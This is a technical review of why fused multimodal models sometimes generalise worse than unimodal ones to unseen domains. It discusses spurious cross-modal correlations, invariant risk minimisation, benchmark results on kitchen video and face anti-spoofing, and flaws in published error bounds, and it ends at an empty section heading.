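# Why multimodal models can generalise worse than unimodal ones under domain shift, and the role of spurious cross-modal correlations

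## Background: several inputs, several domains, and correlations that do not last

A multimodal model is a machine-learning model that takes in more than one kind of input, or modality, such as the pictures and sound of a video, or the colour, depth and infrared images of a face. A unimodal model takes in only one. Engineers add modalities because one can make up for another. For example, a microphone can record the sound of a knife on a chopping board when a hand hides the knife from the camera. But a multimodal model sometimes does worse than a unimodal one on data from a setting that was absent from its training, such as a new kitchen or a new camera, even though it has more information. This problem falls under both multimodal learning, which studies how to combine inputs, and domain generalisation, which studies how to train models that keep working in new settings.

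### Encoders and fusion

Most of these models share a plan. An encoder turns the raw input of one modality into a list of numbers, its features. A fusion module combines the features of all the modalities, and a classifier turns the result into a prediction. In the notation of Yarici and AlRegib (2026), in *MER-DG*, the encoder $f_m$ for modality $m$ produces features $z_m = f_m(x^{(m)})$, and the fusion module $g$ combines them. If $g$ also includes the final classifier, the whole model is

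$$f(x) = g(z_1, \dots, z_M).$$

Late fusion gives each modality its own encoder and combines the features only near the end, often by concatenation, laying the lists of numbers end to end. Early fusion combines the raw inputs before any encoder sees them. Colour, depth and infrared images of the same face share a pixel grid, so they can be stacked as extra channels of one image. *Learning Representation and Synergy Invariances* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on face recognition security, adapts older methods to several inputs by using separate encoders with late fusion where the design allows it and channel stacking elsewhere. Sound and video have no common grid, so late fusion is the usual choice for them.

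Ordinary training of such a model applies the loss only to the fused prediction, so the objective does not require the video encoder to produce features that are useful without the audio.

### Why an extra input should not hurt, and why it can

The expectation that more inputs cannot hurt rests on a sound argument, which Wang, Tran and Feiszli (2019), in *What Makes Training Multi-modal Classification Networks Hard?*, spell out. Take any video-only network. Build an audio-video network with the same video encoder, and set the classifier's weights on the audio features to zero. The two networks make identical predictions. Every video-only solution is thus also available to the larger network, and if $R(f)$ is the expected loss of a predictor $f$ on some distribution of data, then

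$$\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}_{\text{video+audio}}} R(f) \;\le\; \min_{f \in \mathcal{F}_{\text{video}}} R(f).$$

This holds for any distribution, including that of a kitchen not yet filmed, because the minimum over a set cannot be higher than the minimum over any of its subsets.

But the inequality compares the best possible member of each family, which training does not find. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss on a finite set of examples. If the audio features lower that loss, even by coincidence, their weights move away from zero, and a larger network can fit more of these coincidences. Wang and colleagues report that joint training does not find the solution in which the extra inputs have no effect, and that the best unimodal network often performs better even when the training and test settings are the same.

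There is another gap because the training examples may come from the wrong distribution. A predictor could be optimal for the kitchens in the training set and still perform poorly in a new kitchen, and more hours of data from the old kitchens would not close this gap.

### Source and target domains

A domain is a setting that data come from. The survey *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a set of examples drawn from one joint distribution $P_{XY}$ of inputs and labels. Two kitchens are different domains if the pictures differ, if the mix of activities differs, or if the same picture tends to go with a different label. Domain generalisation is the task of learning, from one or more source domains, a predictor with a low expected loss on a target domain that is unavailable during training and has a different distribution from every source domain.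 In the survey's example, a model trains on sketches, cartoons and paintings and then has to classify photographs.

Domain adaptation is a related but easier task than domain generalisation, because the developer may use data from the target domain during training, usually without labels. Domain generalisation allows no target data in training, and a strict protocol also excludes them from every development decision, such as when to stop training.

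*SimMMDG* (Dong, Nejjar et al., 2023) extends the definition to several modalities. Each example has $M$ inputs and one label, and the aim stays the same. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (Dong, Li et al., 2026) distinguishes a multi-source setting, with several labelled source domains, from a harder single-source one.

### Spurious correlations

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard everyday example of a spurious correlation. Someone trains a network to tell cows from camels. Most of the cow pictures show green pasture and most of the camel pictures show desert, so the network can reach a low training error by classifying the landscape. It then fails on a cow on a beach. The link between green and "cow" is real in the training pictures, and it predicts well on new pictures collected the same way. It is spurious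 in that it does not persist when the setting changes.

The usual way of testing models hides this problem. Practitioners shuffle their examples and split them at random into a training set and a test set, so both sets have roughly the same proportion of cows on green backgrounds. Arjovsky and colleagues object that data do not naturally come shuffled. Shuffling also discards the record of where each example came from, which could be used to distinguish lasting correlations from temporary ones.

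A multimodal model can learn a spurious cross-modal correlation, which is a joint pattern of two or more modalities that predicts the label in the source domains but not in the target domain. For example, Yarici and AlRegib describe quiet home kitchens where the sound level jumps exactly when the knife moves in the picture. A model can learn this coincidence of loudness and motion as its sign for "cutting". The background noise of a commercial kitchen destroys the coincidence, although the look of the knife and the rhythm of the chopping are still there.

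### Empirical and invariant risk minimisation

Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Write $R^e(f)$ for the average loss of predictor $f$ on source domain $e$. ERM looks for

$$\min_{f} \; \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{source}}} R^e(f).$$

This means merging the source data and minimising the average loss. Simple merging gives larger domains more weight than the formula does, but the two agree when all domains are the same size. The model may learn any pattern that lowers the average loss, whether or not the pattern holds in a new domain.

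A small model by Arjovsky and colleagues shows what follows from that. An input $X_1$ influences the quantity $Y$ that the model has to predict, and $Y$ influences a further input $X_2$:

$$X_1 \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2), \qquad Y = X_1 + \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2), \qquad X_2 = Y + \mathcal{N}(0,1).$$

There are two source domains, one with $\sigma^2 = 10$ and one with $\sigma^2 = 20$, and in both $X_2$ is almost a copy of $Y$. A least-squares fit to the merged data therefore puts a weight of 15/16 on $X_2$ and 1/16 on $X_1$. Its mean squared error is 0.94, against 15 for a predictor that uses $X_1$ alone. Suppose the target domain has $\sigma^2 = 15$, and $X_2$ there is noise independent of $Y$, with the same variance as before. The error of the two-input predictor rises to about 55, while the error of the one-input predictor stays at 15.

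The example uses two numbers rather than a video and a soundtrack, but it shows the same problem. The extra input helped a lot in the source domains and did great harm in the target domain. The inequality from the previous pages still holds, because a two-input predictor with weights 1 and 0 would have matched the one-input predictor in the target domain, but the source error gives no reason to choose those weights.

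Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed as a remedy, keeps the ERM objective and adds a constraint. It splits the predictor into a representation $\Phi$, which turns the input into features, and a classifier $w$ on top of it:

$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \; \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{source}}} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \;\text{ for every } e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{source}}.$$

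The constraint requires one classifier to be the best available in each source domain. Suppose that cows and camels are equally common, and that in one source domain 80% of the cows stand on grass and 80% of the camels on sand, while in another both figures are 90%. A picture with a green background then shows a cow with probability 0.8 in the first domain and 0.9 in the second. Common loss functions such as cross-entropy are minimised by predicting the correct probability, so no single classifier that sees only the background colour can be optimal in both domains, and the constraint rules out the background as a representation. The animal's shape satisfies the constraint if a given shape is equally likely to be a cow in every source domain.

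The example also shows that IRM works only if the spurious correlation varies among the source domains. If green went with cows 80% of the time in all of them, background colour would pass the test. With a single source domain, the constraint adds nothing to ERM.

The constrained problem is hard to solve, since each constraint contains an optimisation of its own. In practice Arjovsky and colleagues replace it with a penalty:

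$$\min_{\Phi} \; \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{source}}} R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \, \big\| \nabla_{w \mid w=1.0}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2 .$$

Here $\Phi$ makes the prediction, and $w$ is a dummy multiplier fixed at 1. If moving $w$ slightly away from 1 would lower the loss in some domain, the gradient there is not zero, which adds to the penalty. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty relative to accuracy. The penalty only approximates the constraint, and not always reliably.

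### Test beds and metrics

Much of the evidence comes from two collections of video clips, EPIC-Kitchens and Human-Animal-Cartoon (HAC). EPIC-Kitchens consists of first-person recordings of people working in their kitchens. The version used here has eight actions (put, take, open, close, wash, cut, mix and pour) in three kitchens, and each kitchen is a domain. HAC, which Dong and colleagues introduced with their SimMMDG method, has 3,381 clips from the internet, about a thousand per domain. In these clips, humans, animals or cartoon figures perform seven actions (sleeping, watching television, eating, drinking, swimming, running and opening a door). The room and its sounds change between domains in EPIC-Kitchens, while in HAC the kind of figure performing the action changes.

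Both collections offer video, audio and optical flow, a record of how each point in the picture moves from frame to frame. Flow can be computed from the video, but researchers treat it as a separate modality. They usually train on two domains, test on the third, repeat until each domain has been the target, and average the accuracies. Dong and colleagues initialise their encoders with weights learned from large collections of labelled video and sound, so "unseen domain" means unseen in the final round of training.

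The other main test bed is face anti-spoofing, the task of telling a live face from a fake one, such as a printed photograph, a replayed video or a mask. Systems that use a face to unlock a phone or approve a payment rely on it. The modalities are colour, depth and infrared images, and the domains are four public datasets: CASIA-CeFA (C), PADISI-Face (P), CASIA-SURF (S) and WMCA (W). In the main protocol that Lin and colleagues follow, a model trains on three datasets and is tested on the fourth, so "CPS → W" means training on C, P and S and testing on W. Variants of the protocol withhold the depth or infrared images at test time, drop them at random from the training examples, or allow only two source datasets. The datasets differ in cameras and lighting, and often in the kinds of attack they include, so it is hard to tell which of these differences caused a model to fail.

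Researchers in this area rarely report plain accuracy. Half total error rate (HTER) is the mean of two error rates, the share of fakes that the system accepts and the share of live faces that it rejects:

$$\text{HTER} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{false acceptance rate} + \text{false rejection rate}).$$

A system that accepts 10% of the fakes and rejects 4% of the real users has an HTER of 7%. Lower is better, and guessing gives 50%. HTER depends on the threshold for classifying a face as live. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen live face gets a higher "live" score than a randomly chosen fake, so it doesn't depend on that threshold. Higher is better, 100% is perfect, and guessing gives 50%.

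### Three claims about fused models

"Multimodal models generalise worse" can mean at least three things, and papers slide from one to another. A fused model may be less accurate than a unimodal one within the source domains, on fresh examples from the same settings; call this a source deficit. It may be less accurate in the target domain, a target deficit. Or it may lose more accuracy than the unimodal model on the way from source to target, an extra drop. With $A_S$ and $A_T$ for accuracy in the source and target domains, simple algebra connects them:

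$$\underbrace{A_T^{\text{uni}} - A_T^{\text{fused}}}_{\text{target deficit}} \;=\; \underbrace{A_S^{\text{uni}} - A_S^{\text{fused}}}_{\text{source deficit}} \;+\; \underbrace{\big(A_S^{\text{fused}} - A_T^{\text{fused}}\big) - \big(A_S^{\text{uni}} - A_T^{\text{uni}}\big)}_{\text{extra drop}} .$$

Some invented accuracies show how far the three can come apart. A negative deficit means that the fused model is ahead.

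| Fused model, source → target | Unimodal model, source → target | Source deficit | Extra drop | Target deficit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 → 70 | 80 → 65 | −10 | 5 | −5 |
| 70 → 60 | 74 → 64 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 80 → 60 | 78 → 63 | −2 | 5 | 3 |

In the top row, the fused model loses more accuracy under the shift but is still the better model to deploy. In the middle row, it is less accurate than the unimodal model in the target domain, but the shift did not cause this gap, which was just as large in the source domain. Only the bottom row shows a fused model that led in the source domain and fell behind because of the shift, as the two-input predictor did in the regression example. A study that reports only target accuracy cannot distinguish the bottom two rows.

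The fair baseline for a fused model is the strongest unimodal model, preferably chosen on source data, because choosing it after seeing target scores gives the unimodal side an advantage. Beating an audio-only model at recognising kitchen actions, for example, is little evidence for fusion, since audio alone is a weak guide to most of those actions.

Lin and colleagues make two of the three claims. They write in their abstract that multimodal anti-spoofing methods often degrade more than unimodal ones in unseen domains, which is an extra drop. In the introduction, they add that some multimodal models score below their single-modality counterparts, which is a target deficit. The second claim is stronger, because a model with an extra drop may still be the better one to use.

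## Do fused models do worse? Direct comparisons on unseen domains

The most direct test is to train a fused model and a unimodal one on the same source domains and compare them on the same unseen target. Researchers have found mostly small gaps this way, some favouring the fused model and others the unimodal one. The gaps depend on which modality was added and on the target.

### Face anti-spoofing: one method, one target

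*Suppress and Rebalance* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports an early case of a fused model doing worse than a unimodal one on unseen data. The paper tests SSDG, a training method for colour images that groups the live faces from all source datasets together in feature space and keeps each dataset's fakes apart. According to the paper's opening chart, SSDG had an HTER of 24.07% and an AUC of 83.69% on unseen data when it used colour images alone. With depth and infrared images added, the HTER rose to 26.09% and the AUC fell to 82.03%. The paper concludes that current methods, not just SSDG, decline when extended to several modalities.

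The evidence is narrower than that, because the chart covers only one method, SSDG, and probably only one target. Its caption names the protocol but not the target. The two fused figures are identical to those for WMCA in the paper's main table, and the colour-only figures are presumably for WMCA too, though no table repeats them. Averaged over all four targets, fused SSDG has an HTER of 34.22% and an AUC of 70.20%, but the tables give no colour-only SSDG results for comparison. The chart therefore supports a target deficit of about two points of HTER for one method on one dataset. It can't show an extra drop, because that would also require error rates on the source datasets.

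The kind of fusion matters here too. SSDG takes a three-channel colour image as input, so Lin and colleagues stacked the colour, depth and infrared images and used a trainable 1×1 convolution to reduce the stack to three channels. This convolution uses the same weights at every pixel, so it cannot, for example, ignore the depth image only in the corner where the depth sensor failed. When they ran SSDG on a vision transformer with adapters that pass information between modalities, its average HTER fell from 34.22% to 26.13%. This changed both the encoder and the fusion, so it does not isolate the cause. But changing the architecture improved HTER by eight points, so it is hard to blame a two-point deficit on the depth and infrared images themselves.

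### Video and sound in an unseen kitchen

Yarici and AlRegib provide a better test because they also report accuracy in the source domains. On EPIC-Kitchens, they trained a video network, an audio network and a plain late-fusion network that combines the two. The audio network reached only 44.17% in unseen kitchens, so the fused network should be compared with the video network.

| Inputs | Source kitchens | Unseen kitchens | Drop |
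|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 76.45% | 59.46% | 16.99 |
| Video and audio | 77.21% | 59.09% | 18.12 |

The fused model beats the video model by 0.76 points in the source kitchens, so it has no source deficit. In the experiments of Wang, Tran and Feiszli, by contrast, the best unimodal network often outperformed the fused one without any change of setting. Under the shift, the fused model has an extra drop of 1.13 points relative to the video model, which leaves it with a target deficit of 0.37 points. A developer who chose between the two on source accuracy would pick the fused model, which is slightly less accurate in a new kitchen.

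Whether 0.37 points is a real difference depends on how much the results vary between training runs. Yarici and AlRegib averaged over three random seeds, and in their appendix they give the fused model's standard deviation for each held-out kitchen: 0.28, 0.22 and 0.31 points. If these variations are independent, the standard deviation of the average over kitchens is

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\sqrt{0.28^2 + 0.22^2 + 0.31^2} \approx 0.16 .$$

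If they rise and fall together, it is 0.27. The gap exceeds both figures, so on the paper's numbers it is probably more than seed noise. However, the paper gives no spread for the video-only model, and three runs are too few to estimate one reliably.

Other measurements suggest that the true spread is larger. Dong and colleagues trained a plain video-and-audio model with transformer encoders on the same kitchens and found standard deviations of 1.15 to 1.66 points per kitchen. With that spread, the average would vary by about 0.8 points from seed to seed, more than twice the 0.37-point gap. The limited number of test clips adds further uncertainty. Dong and colleagues count 10,094 clips in this version of EPIC-Kitchens, and even if all of them were used for testing, a deficit of 0.37 points in every kitchen would be about 37 clips.

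The same paper also reports fused models that match or beat video alone in unseen kitchens. Plain fusion of video and optical flow reaches 60.57%, and plain fusion of all three modalities reaches 61.47%, two points above video alone. (Yarici and AlRegib report no flow-only model, so video is the stronger of only two unimodal baselines.) Small changes to the video-and-audio model also remove its deficit. With cross-attention, in which one modality's features determine how much weight the other's receive, it scores 59.48%, level with video. It scores 59.82% with weight decay and 60.21% with label smoothing, which trains the classifier towards slightly less confident answers.

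The target deficit is therefore too small and too easily reversed to support a general claim that fusion hurts. The extra drop of 1.13 points is larger, but it is calculated from four noisy accuracies and covers one pair of modalities on one dataset.

### Which added modalities helped

Dong and colleagues also trained a video-only model on HAC. It scored 66.75% on unseen domains, 2.18 points below the 68.93% for plain fusion of video and audio.

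The table below covers the two papers' experiments with two source domains. It lists every case where an ordinarily trained model that already used video was given another modality. The accuracies are averages over unseen domains.

| Source | Dataset | Already present | Added | Accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yarici and AlRegib | EPIC-Kitchens | video | audio | 59.46 → 59.09 | −0.37 |
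| Yarici and AlRegib | EPIC-Kitchens | video | flow | 59.46 → 60.57 | +1.11 |
| Yarici and AlRegib | EPIC-Kitchens | video, flow | audio | 60.57 → 61.47 | +0.90 |
| Yarici and AlRegib | EPIC-Kitchens | video, audio | flow | 59.09 → 61.47 | +2.38 |
| Yarici and AlRegib | HAC | video, flow | audio | 64.96 → 66.06 | +1.10 |
| Yarici and AlRegib | HAC | video, audio | flow | 63.70 → 66.06 | +2.36 |
| Dong and colleagues | EPIC-Kitchens | video, flow | audio | 62.88 → 63.02 | +0.14 |
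| Dong and colleagues | EPIC-Kitchens | video, audio | flow | 59.78 → 63.02 | +3.24 |
| Dong and colleagues | HAC | video | audio | 66.75 → 68.93 | +2.18 |
| Dong and colleagues | HAC | video | flow | 66.75 → 68.11 | +1.36 |
| Dong and colleagues | HAC | video, flow | audio | 68.11 → 67.89 | −0.22 |
| Dong and colleagues | HAC | video, audio | flow | 68.93 → 67.89 | −1.04 |

Nine of the twelve additions helped, with audio helping in four of six cases and flow in five of six, and no loss was much larger than a point. The rows share models, so these are not twelve independent tests. Adding video to a model that had only audio and flow always helped, by between 5.7 and 14.9 points. Flow brought larger gains than audio on EPIC-Kitchens, even though it is computable from the video and so adds no new information, because it presents the input in a form that makes motion easier to learn from.

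A modality's performance on its own is a poor predictor of how much it will improve a fused model. On EPIC-Kitchens, an audio-only model reached 44.17%, but adding audio to video brought no improvement. On HAC, an audio-only model with a strong transformer encoder reached only 28.51%, but adding audio from a smaller encoder raised the video model's average by two points.

Averages over targets also conceal a good deal. These are Dong and colleagues' accuracies for HAC, by target domain:

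| Inputs | Human | Animal | Cartoon | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 77.39 | 74.82 | 48.03 | 66.75 |
| Video, audio | 75.91 | 77.48 | 53.40 | 68.93 |
| Video, flow | 76.93 | 77.59 | 49.82 | 68.11 |
| Video, audio, flow | 73.32 | 76.49 | 53.86 | 67.89 |

Every fused model beats video alone when the target is animals or cartoons, but does worse than video alone when the target is humans. The largest target deficit in these comparisons is 4.07 points, for the three-input model on humans. Dong and colleagues give a standard deviation of 1.78 points for the video-and-audio model on the human target, so that model's deficit of 1.48 points could be noise, but a gap of four points probably isn't. They do not report source accuracies for these models, so we can't tell from the table whether the shift caused the deficit or whether the fused models were already behind on their source domains,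 animals and cartoons.

Specialised training methods only partly change these results. Dong and colleagues tested nine methods, including ordinary training, on each set of inputs. Adding audio to video and flow raised average accuracy for eight of the nine methods on EPIC-Kitchens, but for only five on HAC.

### Taking an input away from a trained model

Another way to test whether a modality helps is to train on all the inputs and withhold one at test time. This takes less compute than training a second model without that input, but it doesn't show how well the second model would do. The first model has learned to expect the missing input, so a fall in accuracy may only show that it cannot cope without it, and the second model might do better. A rise in accuracy is stronger evidence because it occurs despite this handicap, and it shows that the trained model was using the input in a way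 that did harm in the target domain. Strictly, even a rise supports none of the three claims about fused and unimodal models, though a target deficit is the closest.

On HAC, Dong and colleagues found that withholding audio lowered the average accuracy of all nine methods by 0.32 to 3.20 points. On the human target, however, it raised the accuracy of eight of the nine, with the ordinarily trained model rising from 75.91% to 78.88%. The separately trained video model also beat the fused one on this target, so both comparisons suggest that audio hurts accuracy there.

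Dong and colleagues' clearest example involves a change of language. They trained sentiment classifiers on CMU-MOSI, a set of English video reviews with picture, sound and transcript, and tested them on CH-SIMS, a set of Chinese film and television clips. Withholding the text raised accuracy for eight of the nine methods and left the ninth unchanged. The ordinarily trained model improved from 62.80% to 65.86%. Withholding the sound lowered the same model's accuracy by about 17 points, and withholding the picture lowered it by about 18. A change of language alters the text most, so text is the modality one would expect to hurt accuracy.

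The evidence on motor faults is mixed. The models were trained on vibration and sound at one running speed and tested at another. Removing the sound improved ordinary training by 1.17 points and one specialised method by 11.50, but made the other seven methods worse.

*MMDG-Bench* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which shares its name with Dong and colleagues' benchmark, trained twelve face anti-spoofing models on colour, depth and infrared images and withheld inputs at test time. The models depended heavily on depth. Without it, average HTERs rose from 14–22% to 32–49%. Withholding infrared improved the HTER of ten of the twelve models, mostly by less than a point, but worsened the AUC of eight, so infrared made little difference when depth was present.

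When depth was missing, eleven of the twelve models did worse on colour and infrared together than on colour alone, with a higher HTER and a lower AUC. One ordinarily trained model had an HTER of 41.05% with both inputs and 37.07% with colour alone. None of these figures would be acceptable in a working system, since guessing gives an HTER of 50%.

Lin and colleagues reported a similar result in 2024. They write that four methods did better with both depth and infrared missing than with only one missing, but their figures support this for only three. The fourth, a vision transformer with multimodal adapters, had an average HTER of 29.25% without depth and 31.48% without both. All ten methods in that test had a lower average HTER with all three inputs than with colour alone. This is weak evidence for fusion, since the models had been trained with the inputs that were removed for the test,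 but it is hard to reconcile with a general rule that extra sensors make performance worse.

### What a head-to-head comparison leaves open

Baselines differ widely between laboratories. Yarici and AlRegib trained plain video-and-audio fusion on HAC and got 63.70%, while Dong and colleagues got 68.93% using the same method with the same types of encoder, pre-training data and domains. This five-point gap is larger than the effect of adding any modality in the table except video. Comparing Dong and colleagues' video model (66.75%) with Yarici and AlRegib's fused model would show a three-point deficit for fusion on the target domain that neither laboratory observed.

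With a single source domain, the two laboratories even found opposite effects from adding audio to video and flow. Accuracy fell by 0.24 points on EPIC-Kitchens and 0.56 on HAC for Dong and colleagues' ordinarily trained model, but rose by 1.46 and 1.95 for Yarici and AlRegib's. A copying error may have affected some of Yarici and AlRegib's figures. Their single-source tables for pairs of modalities give plain fusion exactly the same accuracy when it is trained on the first kitchen and tested on the third as when it is trained on the third and tested on the second.

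Yarici and AlRegib used one learning rate and one batch size throughout, unless they state otherwise, but the best values for a network with one encoder may not suit a network with two. Training choices can change which model does better, since label smoothing alone turns the fused model's deficit of 0.37 points into a lead of 0.75. That second comparison is no fairer, though, because they do not report a video-only model with label smoothing.

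Zhan and colleagues compared two designs for multimodal models, one that aligns the domains before fusing the modalities and one that fuses first. With transformer encoders on EPIC-Kitchens, which design did better depended on the optimiser. Under SAM, which looks for solutions where small changes in the weights barely affect the loss, the align-first design scored 66.39% and the fuse-first design 65.17%. Under the more common AdamW, the align-first design scored 60.72% and the fuse-first design 67.30%.

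A fused model is also larger, and the extra size could hurt accuracy by itself. In Yarici and AlRegib's set-up, the audio encoder adds 512 features to the video encoder's 2,304, along with its own weights. Size is unlikely to explain the deficit with audio, though, because accuracy rose when the flow encoder added 2,048 features. A direct control would replace the audio encoder with a second video encoder, which would enlarge the network without adding a modality.

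The choice of checkpoint, the saved version of the network that researchers test, is harder to control for. Both papers choose it by accuracy on held-out source data, as they should, but this rule may affect the two models differently. If a coincidence between sound and motion raises source accuracy, the rule favours the version of the fused model that has learned the coincidence best, while a video-only model can't learn it. Some of a measured deficit may therefore come from the choice of checkpoint, and a single accuracy per model does not show how much. Researchers could find out by also recording target accuracy throughout training, provided they used it only for diagnosis.

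## Error bounds that grow with each modality and with uneven classes

Direct comparisons on unseen domains don't settle whether extra modalities raise the error under domain shift, because the differences are small and go in both directions. A proof would settle more, and Lin and colleagues come closest to one in their 2025 paper on face anti-spoofing. They argue that each modality brings its own shift and that these shifts add up. They also argue that a bound on the error loosens because live faces resemble one another while fakes do not, and that extra modalities loosen it further. Both arguments are partly right, but neither shows that a fused model makes more errors than a unimodal one.

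### Measuring the shift of the features

The argument about shift concerns the features that the encoders produce. The Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence measures how different two distributions $P$ and $Q$ are by comparing each with their average $J = \tfrac12(P+Q)$:

$$D_{\text{JS}}(P, Q) = \tfrac12\,\text{KL}(P\,\|\,J) + \tfrac12\,\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,J), \qquad \text{KL}(P\,\|\,J) = \sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{J(x)} .$$

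KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities. With logarithms to base 2, the JS divergence ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 bit for distributions that do not overlap.

Suppose a fair coin toss decides whether a face is drawn from the source or the target domain. The JS divergence is also the average information, in bits, that the face's features alone give about which domain it came from.

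Lin and colleagues define the generalisation risk of a unimodal model as the JS divergence between the source and target distributions of its features. For a multimodal model, they use the joint distribution of all the modalities' features. Neither definition uses labels, so a large risk doesn't necessarily mean many errors. For example, if every face in the target dataset is brighter, and the encoder's features include brightness but the classifier doesn't use it, the features shift without changing the predictions.

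Part of the answer also follows from the definition alone. Extra features never make the coin harder to guess, so with the encoders held fixed, the joint shift is at least as large as the shift of any one modality, even if the classifier gives the added modality no weight. The multimodal model's "risk" is therefore at least as high as a unimodal model's, whatever happens to its accuracy.

### The three-term bound

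Write $P_S$ and $P_T$ for the joint distributions of the features in the source and target domains. Now shuffle each modality's features separately across the source examples, so that the colour features of one face end up with the depth features of another. Each modality keeps its own distribution, but all dependence between modalities disappears. Call the shuffled distributions $\bar P_S$ and $\bar P_T$. Lin and colleagues go from source to target by way of the two shuffled distributions:

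$$D_{\text{JS}}(P_S, P_T) \;\le\; \underbrace{D_{\text{JS}}(P_S, \bar P_S)}_{\text{Risk 2: dependence in the source}} + \underbrace{D_{\text{JS}}(\bar P_S, \bar P_T)}_{\text{Risk 1: shift of the separate modalities}} + \underbrace{D_{\text{JS}}(\bar P_T, P_T)}_{\text{dependence in the target}} .$$

They treat the last term as a constant, since training has no access to the target domain. Risk 2 covers all dependence between modalities in the source, and whether it measures spurious correlation is a separate matter. Risk 1 has a further bound:

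$$D_{\text{JS}}(\bar P_S, \bar P_T) \;\le\; \sum_{m=1}^{M} D_{\text{JS}}\big(P_S(z_m),\, P_T(z_m)\big).$$

Lin and colleagues state this "under mild conditions", but it needs none, as the guessing game shows. Let $B$ be the coin and $I(B; z)$ the information that $z$ gives about it. Then

$$I(B; z_1, z_2) = I(B; z_1) + I(B; z_2 \mid z_1) \;\le\; I(B; z_1) + I(B; z_2).$$

After shuffling, only the coin links the two modalities. The second modality may partly repeat information from the first, so it adds at most what it would give alone. The same argument applies to a third modality.

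To see how well the sum describes the shift, suppose each modality has one yes-or-no feature that is "yes" for 90% of source examples and 10% of target examples.

| Modalities | Risk 1 (bits) | Sum of unimodal shifts (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 1.06 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 1.59 |

The shift grows with each modality, but by less each time, and the sum soon exceeds the maximum possible JS divergence.

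A more serious problem is that the three-term bound is false as Lin and colleagues state it. They need the triangle inequality, under which the distance between two points is never greater than the distance through a third. They state this inequality for the square root of the JS divergence in their appendix, but apply it to the divergence itself in the main text.

The bound can fail when the relation between modalities breaks in the new domain, which is the kind of change that makes multimodal models interesting. In one example, two modalities each have one yes-or-no feature, and each feature is "yes" half the time in both domains. The two features always agree in the source and always disagree in the target. The joint distributions therefore don't overlap, and the left side of the bound is 1 bit. Neither modality shifts on its own, so Risk 1 is zero, and the two dependence terms are 0.31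 bits each. The right side is then 0.62 bits, which is less than the left.

The repair is simple. Writing $a$, $b$ and $c$ for the three terms, the correct inequality is $\sqrt{D_{\text{JS}}(P_S,P_T)} \le \sqrt a + \sqrt b + \sqrt c$, and squaring it gives

$$D_{\text{JS}}(P_S, P_T) \le 3\,(a + b + c).$$

Small values of all three terms still guarantee a small joint shift, but the bound's numerical value is less useful. In the example, the repaired bound is 1.87 bits for a quantity that cannot exceed 1 bit.

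### A version that reaches the loss

Yang and Ma (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Multimodal Machine Learning*, derive a similar sum and connect it to the loss. They measure shift by the chi-square divergence, the average squared relative change in probability. Suppose that modality $m$ shifts by at most $\rho_m$, and let $\gamma_{ij}$ be the correlation between the changes in modalities $i$ and $j$. Neglecting higher-order terms, they bound the joint shift by

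$$\mathcal{B} = \sum_{m} \rho_m + 2\sum_{i<j} |\gamma_{ij}|\sqrt{\rho_i\rho_j},$$

and the highest expected loss under a shift of that size is

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell] + \sqrt{\mathcal{B}}\,\sqrt{\text{Var}(\ell)},$$

where the mean and variance of the loss $\ell$ come from the source distribution. With three modalities that shift equally, $\mathcal{B}$ is three times its unimodal value if the changes are uncorrelated and nine times if they are perfectly correlated. The second term of the loss then grows by a factor of 1.7 or 3, as long as the variance stays the same. But it may not stay the same. A modality that makes the source loss lower and steadier can pay for the extra shift.

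Yang and Ma's result makes the strong assumption that the dependence between modalities, described by a function called a copula, is the same in both distributions, and that the link between inputs and labels is also fixed. This suits a camera whose picture quality declines, but it excludes the kitchen example in which loudness and knife movement are no longer correlated.

### Compact live faces and scattered fakes

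Lin and colleagues' other argument starts from the shape of the two classes. Live faces share skin and facial structure, while fakes differ widely. They assume that a good encoder places live faces in one tight Gaussian cloud around the origin and fakes in a mixture of $K$ clouds, one for each type of attack:

$$z \mid \text{live} \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma_0^2 I_d), \qquad z \mid \text{fake} \sim \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(\mu_k, \sigma_{\text{eff}}^2 I_d).$$

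Here $d$ is the number of features, $\pi_k$ is the share of attack $k$ among the fakes, and $\mu_k$ is the centre of that attack's cloud, which represents the traces the attack leaves. Each cloud of fakes is only slightly wider than the live cloud. The fake class is scattered because its centres are far apart, in directions that Lin and colleagues assume are roughly perpendicular. This difference in shape between the live and fake classes is called class asymmetry.

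Asymmetry causes difficulty for a classifier with a flat boundary, which sorts faces by their position along a single direction. Suppose all $K$ attack centres lie at distance $r$ from the live faces, in perpendicular directions. The best single direction that treats every attack alike places each centre only $r/\sqrt K$ from the live faces along that direction. The separation is therefore $r$ with one attack type and $r/3$ with nine. An unseen tenth attack in another perpendicular direction would get the same score as a live face. This is a good reason to use a boundary that encloses the live faces on all sides, as Lin and colleagues' spherical classifier does.

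Within the source domains, though, Lin and colleagues' own assumptions can favour fusing more modalities. In the multimodal version of the model, $\mu_k$ has one part for each modality. If an attack leaves traces of size $r$ in each of $M$ modalities, and the noise is the same in all of them, the attack's centre lies at distance $r\sqrt M$ from the live faces, and the best flat boundary separates the classes by $r\sqrt{M/K}$. Three modalities therefore separate the classes 1.7 times as well as one. Their pessimistic conclusion comes instead from the complexity of the classifier.

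### The PAC-Bayes bound and its complexity term

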